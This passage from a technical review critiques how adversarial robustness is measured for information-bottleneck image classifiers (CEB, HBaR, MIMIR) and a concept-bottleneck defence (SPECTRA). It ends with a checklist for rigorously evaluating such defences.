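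Changing the attack's loss won't help if the encoder is flat around the image. CEB pulls the codes of each class towards one centre, so an encoder might map everything near an image to almost the same code, then jump to another class further away. The gradient at the image gives little information about where that jump is. Random restarts can help because some of them begin closer to it. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, 80% of images survive one attempt but only 1.2% survive 20.

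Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for their best CEB network and found large flat regions, unlike the smooth slopes typical of adversarially trained networks. The plots suggest the network may be robust only to perturbations much smaller than 8/255.

### HBaR without adversarial training

HBaR adds no noise, but a saturated loss or a flat encoder could still make attacks on it less effective. Wang and colleagues plotted its accuracy on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, under PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack at various strengths. Under both PGD and AutoAttack, HBaR did better than VIB and two other HSIC-based methods in almost all cases.

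HBaR's lead over other weak defences doesn't establish how robust it is. Its 34.85% robust accuracy was measured with PGD, which probably missed some successful attacks, because the undefended network in the same experiment kept 8.57% accuracy and such networks normally fall to zero at this budget.

In the 2025 re-evaluation by Miklautz and colleagues, HBaR was about as accurate as guessing under AutoAttack, even at a smaller budget. It kept 60% of its PGD accuracy and the undefended network kept 61%, so PGD overstated the robustness of both by about the same proportion.

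The attack on IB-RAR's HSIC terms more than halved that method's robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues report no such attack on HBaR, so its robustness at 8/255 without adversarial training remains unproven. HBaR's small gains on top of adversarial training are better supported, because they measured those with AutoAttack.

### MIMIR's adaptive attacks

MIMIR's final classifier has had adversarial fine-tuning, so it starts from a stronger position. Xu and colleagues tested it with two attacks designed around the method. One adds the information penalty to PGD's loss:

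maximise cross-entropy + λ · Î(x+δ; z)

The other attack ignores the labels and pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. Both attacks take 100 steps. The table compares them with ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with information term | Feature attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 56.63% | 56.34% | 56.31% | 78.41% | 53.18% |
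| ConViT-S | 56.35% | 56.20% | 56.16% | 78.52% | 52.54% |
| ViT-B | 58.07% | 57.87% | 57.85% | 80.49% | 54.55% |

Xu and colleagues compare the information attack with 20-step PGD and conclude that the information term helps an attacker slightly. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the attack's extra steps. Compared with 100-step PGD, adding the term fooled the networks on only two to four more images out of 10,000.

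This is because Xu and colleagues used the tiny weight λ from pre-training. With that weight, even normalised HSIC could add at most 0.005 to the attack's loss for a batch of 512, whereas cross-entropy is 0.69 for an image that the network classifies with 50% confidence. The attack was therefore effectively ordinary PGD.

It is also unclear whether an attacker should increase the information term. HSIC can rise without any image changing class, and it can be zero even when every attack succeeds, as with the crossed code in the four-point example. A thorough test would include both positive and negative weights on this term.

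The feature attack was far weaker than PGD. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that MIMIR's features are hard to separate, but the attack's objective may be the reason. If a code is at 3 and the class boundary is at 0, moving the code to 9 is a change of 6 and leaves the class the same, while moving it to −1 is a change of only 4 and flips the class. The feature attack favours the move to 9 because the change is larger. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Sabour and colleagues as the basis for theirs, but that attack moves the features towards those of a chosen target image, which gives the search a useful direction.

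AutoAttack, which uses no knowledge of MIMIR, lowered accuracy by about three points more than the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, so the adaptive attacks add no evidence of robustness.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. ViT-S kept 54.55% accuracy under the information attack at 4/255. But Xu and colleagues report an average of only 42.44% under PGD in their test of training stability, which used the same architecture and also one-step adversarial fine-tuning. They don't explain the 12-point difference. The attacks in the adaptive test may have been weaker than intended.

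Xu and colleagues also plot a smooth loss surface to argue that MIMIR does not hide its gradients. But they plot the loss as the network's weights change, and an attacker changes the image. The relevant test is to vary the image, as Korshunova and colleagues do in their plots.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned MIMIR's encoder on clean images only. After five epochs on CIFAR-10, ViT-S had 93.22% clean accuracy but only 0.55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.01% under PGD after plain masked pre-training. After 50 epochs, the two PGD accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.28% and 0.29%. Ordinary PGD can therefore break a network pre-trained with MIMIR, which suggests that the penalty doesn't obstruct gradients. The results also mean that pre-training alone gives almost no protection once clean fine-tuning has changed the encoder.

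A more demanding test of MIMIR would first raise the weight of the information term until its gradient is as large as that of cross-entropy. It would also replace cross-entropy with differences between raw scores and target each wrong class in turn. Feature attacks would target several layers, not only the encoder's output, and push the features towards those of images from other classes. Researchers could also transfer perturbations from an otherwise identical network trained without the penalty, and run Square Attack with many more queries than AutoAttack allows. An image would count as robust only if all these attacks failed.

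### A 2026 defence of concept layers

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies a different kind of bottleneck, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts attributes that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then predicts the class from those attributes. Sridhar mentions the 2021 re-test as a possible source of ideas for future defences but doesn't re-evaluate VIB, CEB or HBaR. Sridhar's own defence, SPECTRA, rewards the network when changing the predicted class requires a larger change in the concept values, and it has no mutual information penalty.

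Sridhar's results illustrate another way to overestimate robustness. He reports that SPECTRA raised the smallest change needed to alter a prediction from 0.46 to more than 4,200. But the model has 312 concept values between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than √312, or 17.7, apart. If every successful change had to be larger than that, the model would predict the same species for every bird, but it was 61.6% accurate on 15 species.

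The reported number therefore can't be the smallest change that works. The formula may be the cause, because it requires the new class to beat every other class by an exact amount instead of at least that amount. This can demand a much larger change than necessary. The defence trains the network to increase a similar measure, so the network may have learned to exploit the formula.

The accuracy claim also combines results from two settings. Sridhar says SPECTRA keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6% at the setting that produced the 4,200 figure. At the setting he recommends, accuracy was 70.2% and the reported change was 14.3. He shows pixel attacks on individual bird images but reports no robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

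### A checklist for judging a defence

These checks apply to any defence based on limiting information, and most need only a few extra runs:

1. Raise the budget until the attacker can erase the image. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below.
2. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and report that final value.
3. If the network is random, average gradients over many draws, and test the final images with fresh noise.
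4. Attack differences between raw scores as well as cross-entropy.
5. Run query attacks and transfer attacks. If either beats the gradient attack at the same budget, the gradients are probably misleading.
6. Vary the strength and sign of any term added to an adaptive attack, and compare the result with AutoAttack.
7. Count every wrong class as a success for the attacker, even if the attack aimed at a different one.
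8. Train the same network without the penalty, using several random seeds, and attack both versions equally hard.
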